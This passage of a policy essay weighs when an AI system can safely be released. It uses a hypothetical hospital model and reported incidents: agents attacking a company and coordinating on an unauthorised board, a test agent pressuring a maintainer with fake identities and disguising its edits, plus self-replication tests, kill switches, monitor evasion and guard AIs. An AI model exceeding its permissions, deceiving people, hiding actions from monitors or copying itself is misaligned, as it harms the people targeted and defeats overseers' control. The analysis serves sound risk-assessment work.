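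The Hugging Face case is a partial test of this argument, since it involves a real company with working detection. The agents met plenty of friction. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and Forlini reports that most of them failed. But failures did little to set the agents back. The recorded actions cover about 108 hours, so the agents averaged more than 160 an hour. Even if 99 in every 100 had failed, more than one an hour would have worked. Hugging Face concluded that AI agents let an attacker try more routes and replace a failed one faster.

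The defenders also faced delays. Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an openly available model that it could run itself, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

Some real attacks meet hardly any resistance. Security Magazine describes one in which the attackers took less than an hour to move through a victim's cloud account and copy a database. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and urged organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days.

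Defences therefore give organisations more time to respond, but this only helps those with someone on duty. A developer considering releasing Larch can't base its estimate on the best-run hospital, because many others have no security staff at night and an attacker could start with those.

To cause mass harm after breaking in, an attacker still has to reach something that many people depend on and disable it faster than they can find a substitute. Hospital staff can work from paper records for a while, and engineers can operate some equipment by hand, which lengthens the harm time. But repairs can be slow because people must test each fix and sometimes travel to the site, so an attack carried out entirely through software can do damage that takes weeks of human labour to undo.

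### Biological weapons

Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, a laboratory and techniques that take practice. AI can shorten the reading and planning. According to DSIT, AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. But they can't make cells grow faster or a delivery arrive sooner. Even in a fully equipped laboratory, nearly all the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed to complete the core tasks.

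Weeks or months would probably pass between the system first helping an attacker and the first infection. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a user in minutes, so it has plenty of time to decide and act. The harder part is noticing the misuse, because work on a weapon can resemble legitimate research and an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

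People outside the company may notice what it misses. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order, and a colleague can ask what an experiment is for. These checks would weaken if attackers could send their experiments to automated laboratories that did little screening. They also offer less protection against an experienced scientist, who already has a laboratory and a good reason to order materials.

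Once a disease is spreading from person to person, switching off the AI won't stop it. If cases double every three days, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings, which multiplies the number of cases by 1,024. Infected people may pass on a disease before they feel ill, and doctors may take time to recognise an unfamiliar one. Vaccines have to be developed, tested and manufactured, so the response faces the same bottlenecks that slowed the attacker. The developer can respond usefully only before the attacker releases the pathogen, so the decision to release the AI has to rest on what the developer could detect while the attacker is preparing.

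### Gradual gain of influence

A system might also gain power without any attack. A company might let a model recommend suppliers, then approve small payments, and later write the reports managers use to judge its work. Each step would save money and look sensible. But if the model's inclinations conflict with the company's aims, the harm would come from the growing number of decisions that nobody can check or easily reverse.

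Nearly every step in such a process depends on people to sign the contracts, grant the permissions and move the budgets, and they may have years to refuse. But there is no obvious first harmful act from which to measure the response time. Deciding to stop also gets harder as the company comes to rely on the system, and the employees who once did the work may have left.

Something similar happened on a small scale before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents posted the first message on an unauthorised board on 12 May, and responders found such a board while investigating the alert of 27 June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Eight weeks passed between the first message and the day the tests resumed. No one has shown that the agents were seeking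 influence over the company, but its staff noticed parts of a slow change and did not recognise the whole.

How much warning people get depends on how quickly the system's role grows. If a model makes 1% of a company's decisions and its share doubles every six months, it will make 4% after one year, 16% after two and 64% after three. A yearly review would give managers two chances to act before the model made most of the decisions, provided they weren't relying on reports the model had written.

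## Would release give it an ability it lacks in confinement?

How much harm a system could do, and how quickly, depends on what it can reach and use. Some systems already have everything they need to cause mass harm except a way past their confinement. Others also lack something essential, such as money, helpers or months of uninterrupted work, which they would get only through release.

### Existing and acquired ability

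One way to tell whether a system can already do mass harm or would gain that ability only through release is to ask what would happen if confinement failed for a day. A system that already had the ability could do the harm that day, while one that didn't would still lack something it needed when its keepers restored the restrictions.

OpenAI's agents already had the ability to do serious harm, though not mass harm. They had the skill to attack a company and needed only the lapse in confinement that let them reach Hugging Face. A system that needed a laboratory, suppliers and a hired assistant to do harm could have done much less with the same lapse.

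If the AI would gain the dangerous ability only through release, confinement removes most of the danger, and the keepers can choose which missing part of the ability to withhold. If the AI already has the ability, confinement must not fail. Even a barrier with only a 1% chance of failing each month has about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of failing at least once in a year, so the keepers need stronger confinement whether or not they plan a release. A few systems could do harm without any failure of confinement, for example by writing flawed code that the developer ships to customers.

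A list of the powers that keepers deliberately grant an AI is not enough to judge the danger of releasing it, because an AI can also obtain access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did. Such a list would be enough if AI could still do harm only through the power people put directly in its control, as Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which was a fair description of AI at the time.

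### What release adds

Internet access lets a system look up information and send data to other computers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that teaching a model to use a web browser improved its performance on one set of questions as much as training it with at least 13 times the computing power. Sending data matters more for harm than reading it, because it lets a system act on other people's computers.

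With tools and accounts, an AI can do things it could otherwise only advise people to do. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots so that it could carry out chemical experiments as well as describe them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, examined more than 1,000 public connections between AI agents and financial tools. Over the first half of 2025, new connections increasingly let agents move assets or make trades, whereas earlier ones had mostly let them read data.

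With money and an account to spend it from, a system could buy things its keepers never granted, including computing power and human labour. More computing power would let it run more copies of itself or work longer on each problem. Extra copies add little if they all make the same mistake. They help most when they try different approaches and share what works, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

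People can do things for a system that it can't do through software. A hired courier can collect a package, and an employee who believes a false story can approve a payment. In 2025 tests, AISI found that models had some success at persuading simulated people. Another AI system can be useful in a similar way, because it may have a permission that the released system lacks and may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads.

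Evaluators can easily overlook the time and memory a system may gain on release, because most tests last hours. A released system that keeps notes can learn from its failures and wait for a rare opportunity. If an opportunity arises on one day in a thousand, a system that runs for a day will almost certainly miss it, but one that runs for a year has about a 31% chance of encountering at least one.

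Users who modify a system can also remove restrictions that the developer relied on. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusal of harmful requests. How much this adds to the danger depends on what attackers could do anyway. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described a review in which they and their collaborators found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. One study they cite found that people with open models did no better at a simulated bioweapons task than people with only the internet.

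Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for image generators, because people had widely used modified versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Their evidence on language models dates from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it is too old to show that a 2026 model adds nothing. But for misuse, a developer should make the same comparison they did and measure what release adds to the tools an attacker already has.

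### Measuring the effect of each kind of access

Testers can measure what a kind of access adds by giving a system the same tasks with and without it:

added ability = success rate with the access − success rate without it

The model, the instructions and the computing power must be the same in both sets of runs, or the difference may have another cause.

The effect of one kind of access can depend on which others the system has. A system given only money or only an account may fail every time, but succeed in a third of its attempts when given both. Testing one kind of access at a time would miss this. Testing every combination would require many more attempts, because the eight kinds of access above allow 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Telling a 5% success rate from a 15% one takes roughly 140 attempts per combination, or about 36,000 in total.

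Testers can use fewer attempts by running two sets of tests. In the first, they give the sealed system one kind of access at a time. In the second, they start with everything the planned release would include and remove one kind of access at a time. This takes 18 settings, or about 2,500 attempts. The first set shows which kinds of access are dangerous alone, and the second shows which ones the dangerous combination depends on, which the developer needs to know to decide what to withhold.

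These tests still take place in an artificial setting, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting will carry over to another. Testers can make the setting more realistic by using the real internet, but this exposes real people to the system before anyone has decided to release it.

### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

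AISI learned about this risk in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new practice network with an existing one. Seven models attempted the challenges in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs (about 8%), agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

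| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8% average is therefore a poor guide to any one model. The counts also overstate the number of separate decisions, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. One left accounts and materials online that agents in later runs found and used.

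The agents used an internet connection they already had and did not break out of anything. Without that connection, they could not have reached the maintainer or left anything for later agents. But the exercise compared two practice networks, not two levels of access, so it can't show whether agents without a connection would have been any less inclined to cheat.

The exercise is also weak evidence of how often released models would behave this way. The tasks were hard, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI also found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

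AISI says its test conditions do not reflect how developers offer these models to the public. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 because, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers it to invited users without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart.

The outside world also had obstacles that a practice network lacks, such as a person who read the code and was suspicious. AISI found no evidence that anyone had come to harm, but it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A released system would meet many more people, some of them less careful. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

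### Self-replication

A system that can copy itself onto computers its keepers don't control could use one kind of access to gain others. Each copy adds computing power and time, and may have its own accounts. A developer that grants internet access but withholds extra computing power should therefore check whether the system could use the internet to get more computing power.

RepliBench, AISI's test of self-replication, divides replication into component skills: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model, installing it on a new machine and keeping it running there. Most of the tasks are simplified versions of real ones. In early 2025 the best model scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would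 reach 50%.

AISI's trends report compares models on 11 of the RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. Replication needs every step to work, so a model with a 60% chance at each of four steps would replicate only about 13% of the time.

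In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a vulnerable machine on a test network and start a working copy of a model there. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, though it copied a Qwen model, not itself. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 in none. Successful copies could then attack new targets. At a 33% success rate, a copy that made four attempts would produce 1.3 more on average, so the number of copies would grow if nobody removed them.

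The network was an easy target because the researchers had planted weaknesses in it. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly" and doubts that the models would do as well on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through such a network for every new copy would be very easy to notice.

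Small models weaken this second objection, since they need less data and less powerful machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match these models by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Such copying might be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, and the simplified tests leave out many obstacles that real devices would present.

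In these experiments the researchers asked for replication, so the results measure whether models can replicate and give little evidence about whether they are inclined to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of inclination in which an agent manages a computing service under heavy load. The agent has real tools for starting new copies, but its instructions never mention replication. The researchers look at whether it decides to copy itself in response to the load. At the end of 2025 AISI knew of no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

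### Gains after release

A system can also become more capable after testing ends, even if its access stays the same. Users may build better software around it, use more computing power on each task or retrain it for a special purpose.

Davidson and colleagues compared such improvements by estimating how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques they studied matched the gain from more than a fivefold increase, and some matched the gain from more than a twentyfold one. Any retraining typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so people who could not build an advanced model could still improve one. The individual estimates are rough because they rely on other researchers' published results, which may over-represent tests where a new technique looks good. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining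 several techniques on the same task.

Later evidence supports the general point. AISI's trends report compares models running in basic software with models running in the best software outsiders had built for them. In late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by the end of 2025, but AISI couldn't tell whether better software had stopped helping or the problems had become too easy to show a difference. Retraining can matter even more than size. In AISI's experiments on political persuasion, small open models rivalled much larger ones after researchers trained them to persuade.

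Retraining may also restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. In October 2026 AISI assessed open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but further training could undo it.

Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protections begin before the model reaches the capability the developer considers dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, a model passed a task even if it succeeded only 10% of the time, and it counted as over the threshold once it passed half the tasks.

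A developer can estimate the size of the margin from the gain it expects before it next tests the system and can change its access:

level at which to act ≈ dangerous level ÷ expected gain before the next review

If a 10% success rate would be dangerous and the developer expects better software to double the rate within six months, the developer should act when the rate reaches 5%. It can use a smaller safety margin if it reviews the AI more often and can monitor use and withdraw access between reviews. Nobody can recall open weights, so their margin has to cover every improvement that anyone might make later, and no one has a reliable estimate of how much those improvements would add.

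### A worked example

Suppose Larch's developer wants to offer it to hospitals with four additions: it could read the internet, keep notes between sessions, use ten times as much computing power and change live systems. Testers simulate a group of hospital networks and tell Larch to disable 100 sites within 12 hours, the developer's response time. They run 1,000 attempts at each setting. The developer considers a 10% success rate dangerous but acts at 5%, for the reason above.

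| What Larch has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the sealed test | 0% |
| Internet reading only | 1% |
| Notes only | 1% |
| Extra computing power only | 2% |
| Live changes only | 3% |
| Live changes and extra computing power | 16% |
| All four additions | 27% |
| All except extra computing power | 7% |
| All except live changes | 3% |
| All except live changes, after retraining | 9% |

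Each of the four additions alone leaves Larch below 5%, so a developer that tested them separately might have approved them all. Together they take it far past the dangerous level. Withholding the extra computing power lowers the rate to 7%, which is below 10% but leaves too little room for later gains. Withholding live changes lowers it to 3%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 4%.

The developer should therefore offer the version that reports faults and leaves repairs to people. It can let this version read the internet, keep notes and use the extra computing power. The developer should also keep the model on its own servers and refuse requests to retrain it, because retraining triples the success rate even without live changes.

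The 3% figure applies only if the hospitals use Larch as the testers assumed. If a technician applies every repair Larch suggests without reading it, Larch can in practice change live systems, and the figure in the table for that is 27%.

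## Could its keepers stop it after release?

If Larch's developer found that hospitals were applying the system's repairs without reading them, it would want to withdraw the system, at least from those hospitals. Four conditions must hold for that to work. The keepers must know where every copy is running, have the technical means and legal power to halt those copies, and be willing to accept the losses from halting them. The system must also be unable to prevent the shutdown.

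If any one condition fails, the system keeps running. If each of the four independently had a 95% chance of holding when needed, all of them would hold about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one attempt in five to stop the system would fail.

### From internal deployment to open weights

Each condition gets harder to meet as a developer releases a system more widely.

| Degree of release | Where copies run | Power to halt them | Cost of stopping | The system's chance to prevent it |
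|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | On machines the developer controls | Direct | Delayed research | Depends on its access to company systems |
| Limited release | On known machines, for known users | Direct, with contracts to support it | Lost work at a few firms | Also depends on what those firms connect |
| General access | On known machines, but inside countless outside products | Direct, though partners may have to act too | Disruption for millions | Greater, through many more connections |
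| Open weights | Anywhere | None over copies already downloaded | No payment can secure a recall | It has no central stop to prevent |

OpenAI once withdrew a model while only its own staff were using it. The model could work for long periods on open-ended problems, and in a limited trial it took actions its users had not authorised. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access, added tests based on what had gone wrong, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored the model on a restricted basis.

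Even at this stage, the system may be able to interfere with attempts to stop it. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure, and the company accepts that this raises the risk. A model that can change a company's infrastructure might be able to change the tools meant to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites recent research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted being shut down.

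OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, partly because, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained, open weights cannot be recalled. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and anyone who has one can publish it again. Authorities could still press cloud companies not to run a very large model, which few people have the hardware to run themselves. This would slow misuse, but it would not affect a group with enough hardware of its own or a smaller model of similar ability.

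### The halt of September 2026

When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet on 20 September 2026, staff took far longer to stop it than to notice it. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report. The model received its first reply from outside at 9:50, an alert came at 10:02, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. An automatic stop should then have ended the run, but it failed, which caused confusion over whether to end the run at all. Staff stopped it by hand at 12:34, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the first reply.

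OpenAI knew where the model was running and could stop it, so most of the delay came from deciding whether to do so. The company had already adopted a rule that staff must halt the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). Under that rule, the run should have ended by about 10:32.

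In November OpenAI announced that a stop order now takes effect on research workloads within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company already had tools to take down the models it offers to outside users. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when somebody or something gives the order. OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped work.

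A faster stop would have made little difference in September if staff had still taken two and a half hours to decide. An automatic order at 10:02 would have ended the run before 10:03. But automatic orders also stop harmless work when an alarm is false. The monitor that raises the alarm is an AI model too, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, so the keepers depend on one model to check another.

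Besides stopping the single run, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the time to restrict internet access and repair weaknesses that its own agents had found in tests. OpenAI had promised to slow or stop the development or deployment of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, and the halt is good evidence that it will accept a real setback to do so. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a popular product, because the halt covered research and internal use.

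Outsiders could confirm only part of the repair work. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a 35-second stop doesn't help if nobody sees the actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

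Keepers can also accidentally lose the means of stopping a system. In December 2024 a new service for collecting performance data overloaded OpenAI's servers and locked its engineers out of the controls they needed to remove the service. The company had noticed the fault minutes before customers did, but the repair took about three hours, according to Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI spiega il blackout di ChatGPT*. A developer therefore needs a way to stop its models that still works when its ordinary controls fail.

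### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of keepers withdrawing a released model is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. At the same time as Fable 5, it had launched Mythos 5, a less restricted version reserved for invited partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), the order came from the Department of Commerce. It applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off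 access for everyone and announced the shutdown the same day (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

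Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the suspension withheld very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

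Users lost access to Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat and coding products and on the cloud platforms that resell it, but they could still use the company's older models. The defenders working with Mythos 5 lost access to a model that Anthropic considered better than any other at finding software flaws, and the government did not let a group of US organisations use it again until 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann counts 19 days, up to the day access returned.

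The model came back with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

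The speed of the shutdown is good evidence that a government can quickly cut users off from a popular model if the model runs on servers the developer controls and the developer obeys. But the order was aimed at foreign nationals and also cut off American users. Keepers who can only cut off everybody or nobody may hesitate when a danger is real but limited. People running an open-weight model on their own machines would have kept their access. That appeals to users who fear a sudden cut-off, but it is also why keepers cannot contain such a model.

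### When people depend on the system

Few organisations could have reorganised their work around Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. Withdrawing a system after three years would be much harder. Anthropic has announced that the technology company DXC will build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and that the consulting firm TCS will give it to 50,000 employees and use it to build products for healthcare and the public sector. Such customers can't easily return to an older way of working if the people who knew it have left.

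Dependence affects how much evidence the keepers need before they act. Suppose a warning has probability p of being real, that the system would do harm H if it kept running, and that switching it off would itself do harm C. Stopping does less harm on average than continuing when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose Larch's developer fears a failure that would seriously injure 1,000 patients. In the first month, hospitals still have engineers who can do Larch's work, and switching it off would seriously injure one patient. The developer should then stop Larch if a warning of the failure has more than a 0.1% chance of being real. Three years later, most of those engineers have gone and a shutdown would seriously injure 200 patients, so the chance would have to be more than 20%. A warning with a 5% chance of being real would therefore justify a shutdown in the first month but not three years later.

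An army would face a similar but more dangerous problem. If it used an AI to plan operations or direct its defences, switching the system off during a war could give the enemy an advantage. Commanders might therefore keep using a system they no longer trusted, even if it did nothing to resist a shutdown.

The developer can limit dependence by keeping something else ready to do the work. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models during the suspension. Hospitals using Larch could keep a few engineers in practice, and the developer could run an earlier version that it trusts more. If this cut the injuries a shutdown would cause from 200 to 20, a 2% chance of a real danger would again be enough to justify stopping Larch. But spare staff and systems cost money every year, and a hospital that hasn't needed them for a long time will be tempted to cut them.

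### A system outside its keepers' hands

In the worst case, a dangerous system is running on computers its keepers don't control, perhaps because it copied itself there or someone stole its weights. The developer can't recall stolen weights any more than it can recall weights it has published. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to protect model weights.

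The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels of severity. At level 3, several systems in real use show the same pattern of misbehaviour. At level 4, incidents are widespread, harm is measurable, and there is evidence that systems are hiding what they do. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Keepers who wait for proof of harm before withdrawing a system may therefore have only level 4 in which to act. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing immediately in making society more resilient, so that an AI has less to attack.

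In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do about a system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considers only options with global reach that one country could use alone at short notice, and finds three.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside. The pulses could also wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI,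 and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting its main junctions and undersea cables. This would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 cables in use or planned, besides satellites and private networks, and many of the organisations that run them are outside the United States. A capable AI might also find other ways to connect. The shutdown would harm hospitals, banks and emergency services, and existing copies of the AI would keep running on the machines they had already reached. People would then have to remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

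Vermeer's last option is to use other software against the AI. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control.

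Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning together before one begins. His conclusion applies to an AI that can survive without human help, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. An AI that has reached only a few dozen rented machines would be much easier to stop, provided that someone finds them in time.

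Governments would also have to identify the threat. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their central needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. The agents would have more time to spread while governments investigated.

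Some writers would rather protect an AI's potential targets than try to recall it after release. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop even a superintelligent AI at the moment it tried to do harm, open models would no longer threaten human survival, whoever controlled them. This defence doesn't depend on recalling anything, but it requires defenders to secure a vast number of hospitals, power stations and networks, including those whose owners have little money or skill, against a system that may be cleverer than the defenders.

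### Using other AI systems as guards

Keepers might also use other AI systems to subdue a dangerous one. These guards could work faster and watch more activity than people can. Hugging Face, for example, caught OpenAI's agents with the help of AI. The guards could also have more computing power, since they could use whole data centres while an escaped system might have to steal processing power from scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that keepers put on the guards.

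Barrett and Baum call this arrangement AI enforcement. They write that for it to work, the guards must be both able and motivated to stop the other AI. More intelligent systems may make better guards. The first AI to gain a large advantage might keep it, and in that case its developers would need to have designed it as a guard from the start.

The guards may share the faults of the system they are meant to stop. Suppose a developer uses three guards, each of which misses a dangerous act 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same act 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But if they are built from the same model and half of each guard's misses come from a flaw they all share, all three fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often. Adding a fourth guard built from that model would hardly help, because it would probably have the same flaw.

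A flawed inclination shared by the guards would be worse than a shared blind spot, because the guards might join in the released AI's misbehavior. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face after sharing their methods. Nobody had assigned those agents to guard one another, so the attack doesn't prove that guards would do the same, but it makes it hard to assume that they would act independently. Using guards from different developers would reduce the problem, but wouldn't remove it if the developers had trained their models on similar data and by similar methods.

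Guards can also fall behind the systems they may have to stop. If keepers test each new guard for months before trusting it, the guards in service will be older than the newest systems. Skipping the tests would put an unproven AI in charge of stopping another. Vermeer raises a similar difficulty for hunter/killer AI. To win, it may need as much independence as its target, but its keepers have to restrict it to stay in control, and it may be impossible to give it enough independence while keeping that control.

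### A rehearsed withdrawal

Keepers can test whether they could stop a system that still runs on servers they control by rehearsing its withdrawal. The developer invents an emergency and times its staff as they cut off access for some or all users. It names in advance the person with authority to give the order, and a deputy in case that person is unavailable.

Suppose Larch's developer assumes it can respond to an attack within 12 hours. It holds a rehearsal at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the staff on duty, and another a month later.

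| Step | First rehearsal | Second rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the alert | 40 min | 20 min |
| They reach someone who may give the order | 6 h 30 min | 15 min |
| That person decides | 3 h | 30 min |
| The servers stop answering | 1 min | 1 min |
| Staff confirm that no copy is still running | 4 h 10 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Total | 14 h 21 min | 3 h 36 min |

The first rehearsal takes more than two hours longer than the developer had assumed. The developer's estimate that Larch would succeed in 3% of attacks also no longer holds, because the testers had given Larch only 12 hours. Before the second rehearsal, the developer puts an officer on duty at all times who may stop Larch without asking anyone, and promises not to punish false alarms. It doesn't change the shutdown mechanism, because that part had taken only a minute.

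A useful rehearsal recreates past failures. Staff should try to cut off one hospital or one country without cutting off the rest, which Anthropic could not do by nationality in June. They should also try it without their usual controls, which OpenAI lost in 2024, and with the cloud companies that resell the system taking part. The developer should actually switch Larch off for an hour or two at at least a few hospitals that have agreed to it. Otherwise nobody will learn whether the engineers can still do the work by hand, or how much harm a longer shutdown would do.

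The developer should repeat the exercise as more hospitals adopt Larch, because withdrawing it from two thousand customers may be slow and harmful even if withdrawing it from twenty was easy. It should compare the slowest withdrawal, not the average, with the time Larch would need to cause mass harm. If the withdrawal takes longer, the developer can limit Larch's permissions or the number of sites it serves until withdrawal is fast enough.

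Rehearsals are poor evidence of whether Larch would resist a real shutdown, because it might cooperate if it recognised the rehearsal as practice. The developer can study this separately by giving a sealed copy an opportunity to interfere with its own shutdown, though the copy might recognise that test too. Managers may also be more willing to shut Larch down in a rehearsal, when they know the service will be back within hours, than when an airline or a ministry is calling to object. A developer that plans to publish Larch's weights can't rehearse a withdrawal at all, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

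## What it costs to keep the system confined

A developer that doubts it could withdraw a system after release may decide not to release it. Other people then go without its benefits, the developer pays for the restrictions, and the system can still cause harm while confined.

### Benefits people go without

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began as a biologist and moved into AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still expects great benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and quality of life. His company sells AI, so his expectations are weak evidence of how large these benefits will be.

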